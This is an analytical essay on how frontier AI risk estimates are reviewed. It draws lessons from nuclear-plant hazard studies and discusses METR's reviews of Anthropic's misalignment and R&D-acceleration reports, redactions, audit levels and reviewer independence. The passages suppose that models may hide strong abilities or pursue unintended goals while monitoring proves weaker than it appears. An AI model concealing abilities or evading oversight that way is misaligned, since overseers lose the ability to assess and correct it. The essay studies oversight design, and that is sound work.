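The committee's procedure gives experts distinct roles. A *proponent* argues for one model and defends it. An *evaluator* weighs all the models impartially and helps express the range of views that the evidence can support. The same person may do both, but must say which role they are in. In the more elaborate studies, a panel of *reviewers* follows the work from the start and questions both the science and the procedure. The panel doesn't have to argue that the hazard estimate is too low, so its review is less one-sided than an adversarial one.

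Between 2000 and 2004, Switzerland used the most elaborate version of the SSHAC procedure in a study of its nuclear plants. The study estimated considerably higher seismic hazards than earlier studies had, and the plants' operators paid for a second study to reduce the uncertainty. The Swiss regulator accepted only part of the second study's results, so the procedure had not ended the dispute.

An SSHAC study produced a shared model of where earthquakes start, and nearly all nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States used it to reassess their hazards after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. At many plants, the new estimates exceeded the shaking that engineers had designed for. Some of that increase came from new data rather than from the review. But the case shows that people can challenge a shared method while building it, before anyone relies on it.

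These studies take years, which is far too long for each new AI model. An AI regulator could reserve them for the parts of a shared method that change slowly, such as the structure of the chain and the number of attackers, and use a quicker review for each developer's test results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest equivalent in AI is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is "low". METR therefore had to review a qualitative argument rather than a calculated number.

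On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

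The difference in reasons matters more than the shared conclusion because it affects what we can expect of later models. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor with similar training might be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance weakens with each more capable release.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 8.6%. If the method missed a high risk just 20% of the time, a "low" result would reduce that chance to 2.3%.

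The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast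 would not have surprised them.

METR's estimate depended heavily on its method. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

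Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since competitors could learn from how a company speeds up its research. But outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary, or whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

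METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. This is much better than not disclosing the redactions, but a regulator could go further and require the developer to show the unredacted evidence to a second reviewer, who would publish only whether it supported the conclusion.

Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.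 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much reviewers get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes the top two as infeasible for now.

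METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 looks closest to the lowest level. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, along with background information from earlier work. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. The November study, which had staff inside the company, was closer to the second level.

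Deeper audits could cover how the company trains its models and divides its computing power, as well as its records of safety decisions. To protect secrets, the company might let only a few auditors read the most sensitive material, at its offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, could receive the full report, while the public received a redacted one.

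More access does not by itself make an audit adversarial, since an auditor could read every file and still check only whether the developer followed the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors set their own criteria and measurements instead of accepting the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An audit would also lapse when an important assumption behind it stopped being true. This rule would suit METR's October verdict, which depended on the models' limited abilities.

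### Dependence on the company under review

Reviewers who need a company's permission to see its evidence have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.

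METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Refusing payment removes one kind of dependence, but a reviewer still needs the company to grant access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving METR employee-like access and ruled out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. A law could give reviewers a right to the evidence, or let a regulator choose the reviewers and set their terms.

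An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists including Esther Duflo instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the common fund. Rechecking would be harder, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way they can measure pollution.

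A regulator could also pay reviewers for the errors they find. Suppose an extra month of work costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing a serious mistake. A reviewer on a fixed fee has no financial reason to do the work, but a reward of more than $1 million would make it worthwhile on average. The payment should depend on how much the error changes the estimate, or reviewers will collect money for trivial errors. Even then, they would concentrate on errors they can prove, such as a wrong time limit, and neglect assumptions nobody can test, such as how many groups would attempt a catastrophic attack.

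### Few reviewers with similar training

The people who could review a frontier AI risk estimate are few and closely connected. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including three from METR and two from SaferAI who also helped write Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper on risk models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR in September. Someone who has worked inside a company knows where to look for problems but may also have absorbed its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves between companies and auditors in both directions, which would make reviewers more independent but, for a while, even scarcer.

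If one organisation reviews every developer, its blind spots lead to the same errors in every review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already assesses risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Seeing several companies helps a reviewer notice when one does something unusual, but not when all of them make the same mistake.

A separate risk estimate can miss the same danger as the first, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the plant's reactor vessel, but it let the plant run until February 2002, partly on the basis of its own risk estimate. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of the steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. That estimate had focused on the danger of a nozzle breaking off and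 had not allowed for such severe corrosion.

AI reviewers may not supply a different view either. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but it is a poor judge of whether models like itself have hidden abilities. Other companies' models often make the same mistakes as Claude.

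Rotating reviewers keeps them from becoming too comfortable with a company, but it helps much less if the replacements all have the same training. Suppose that reviewers with the usual training each have a 60% chance of spotting any given mistake in one half of all mistakes, and never spot those in the other half. Two such reviewers will find 42% of all mistakes, and a third will raise this to 47%. If the third is instead an outsider with a 20% chance of spotting any given mistake, the total rises to 54%, even though the outsider would find fewer mistakes alone than either of the other two.

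For a ransom estimate, the outsider might be someone who investigates insurance fraud or negotiates with ransom gangs. They would need time to learn how AI tests work, and replacing the whole team every year would waste what the previous team had learned. A regulator could keep one experienced reviewer for several rounds and bring in a new one from another field each time. Both would write down their objections before discussing them with each other.
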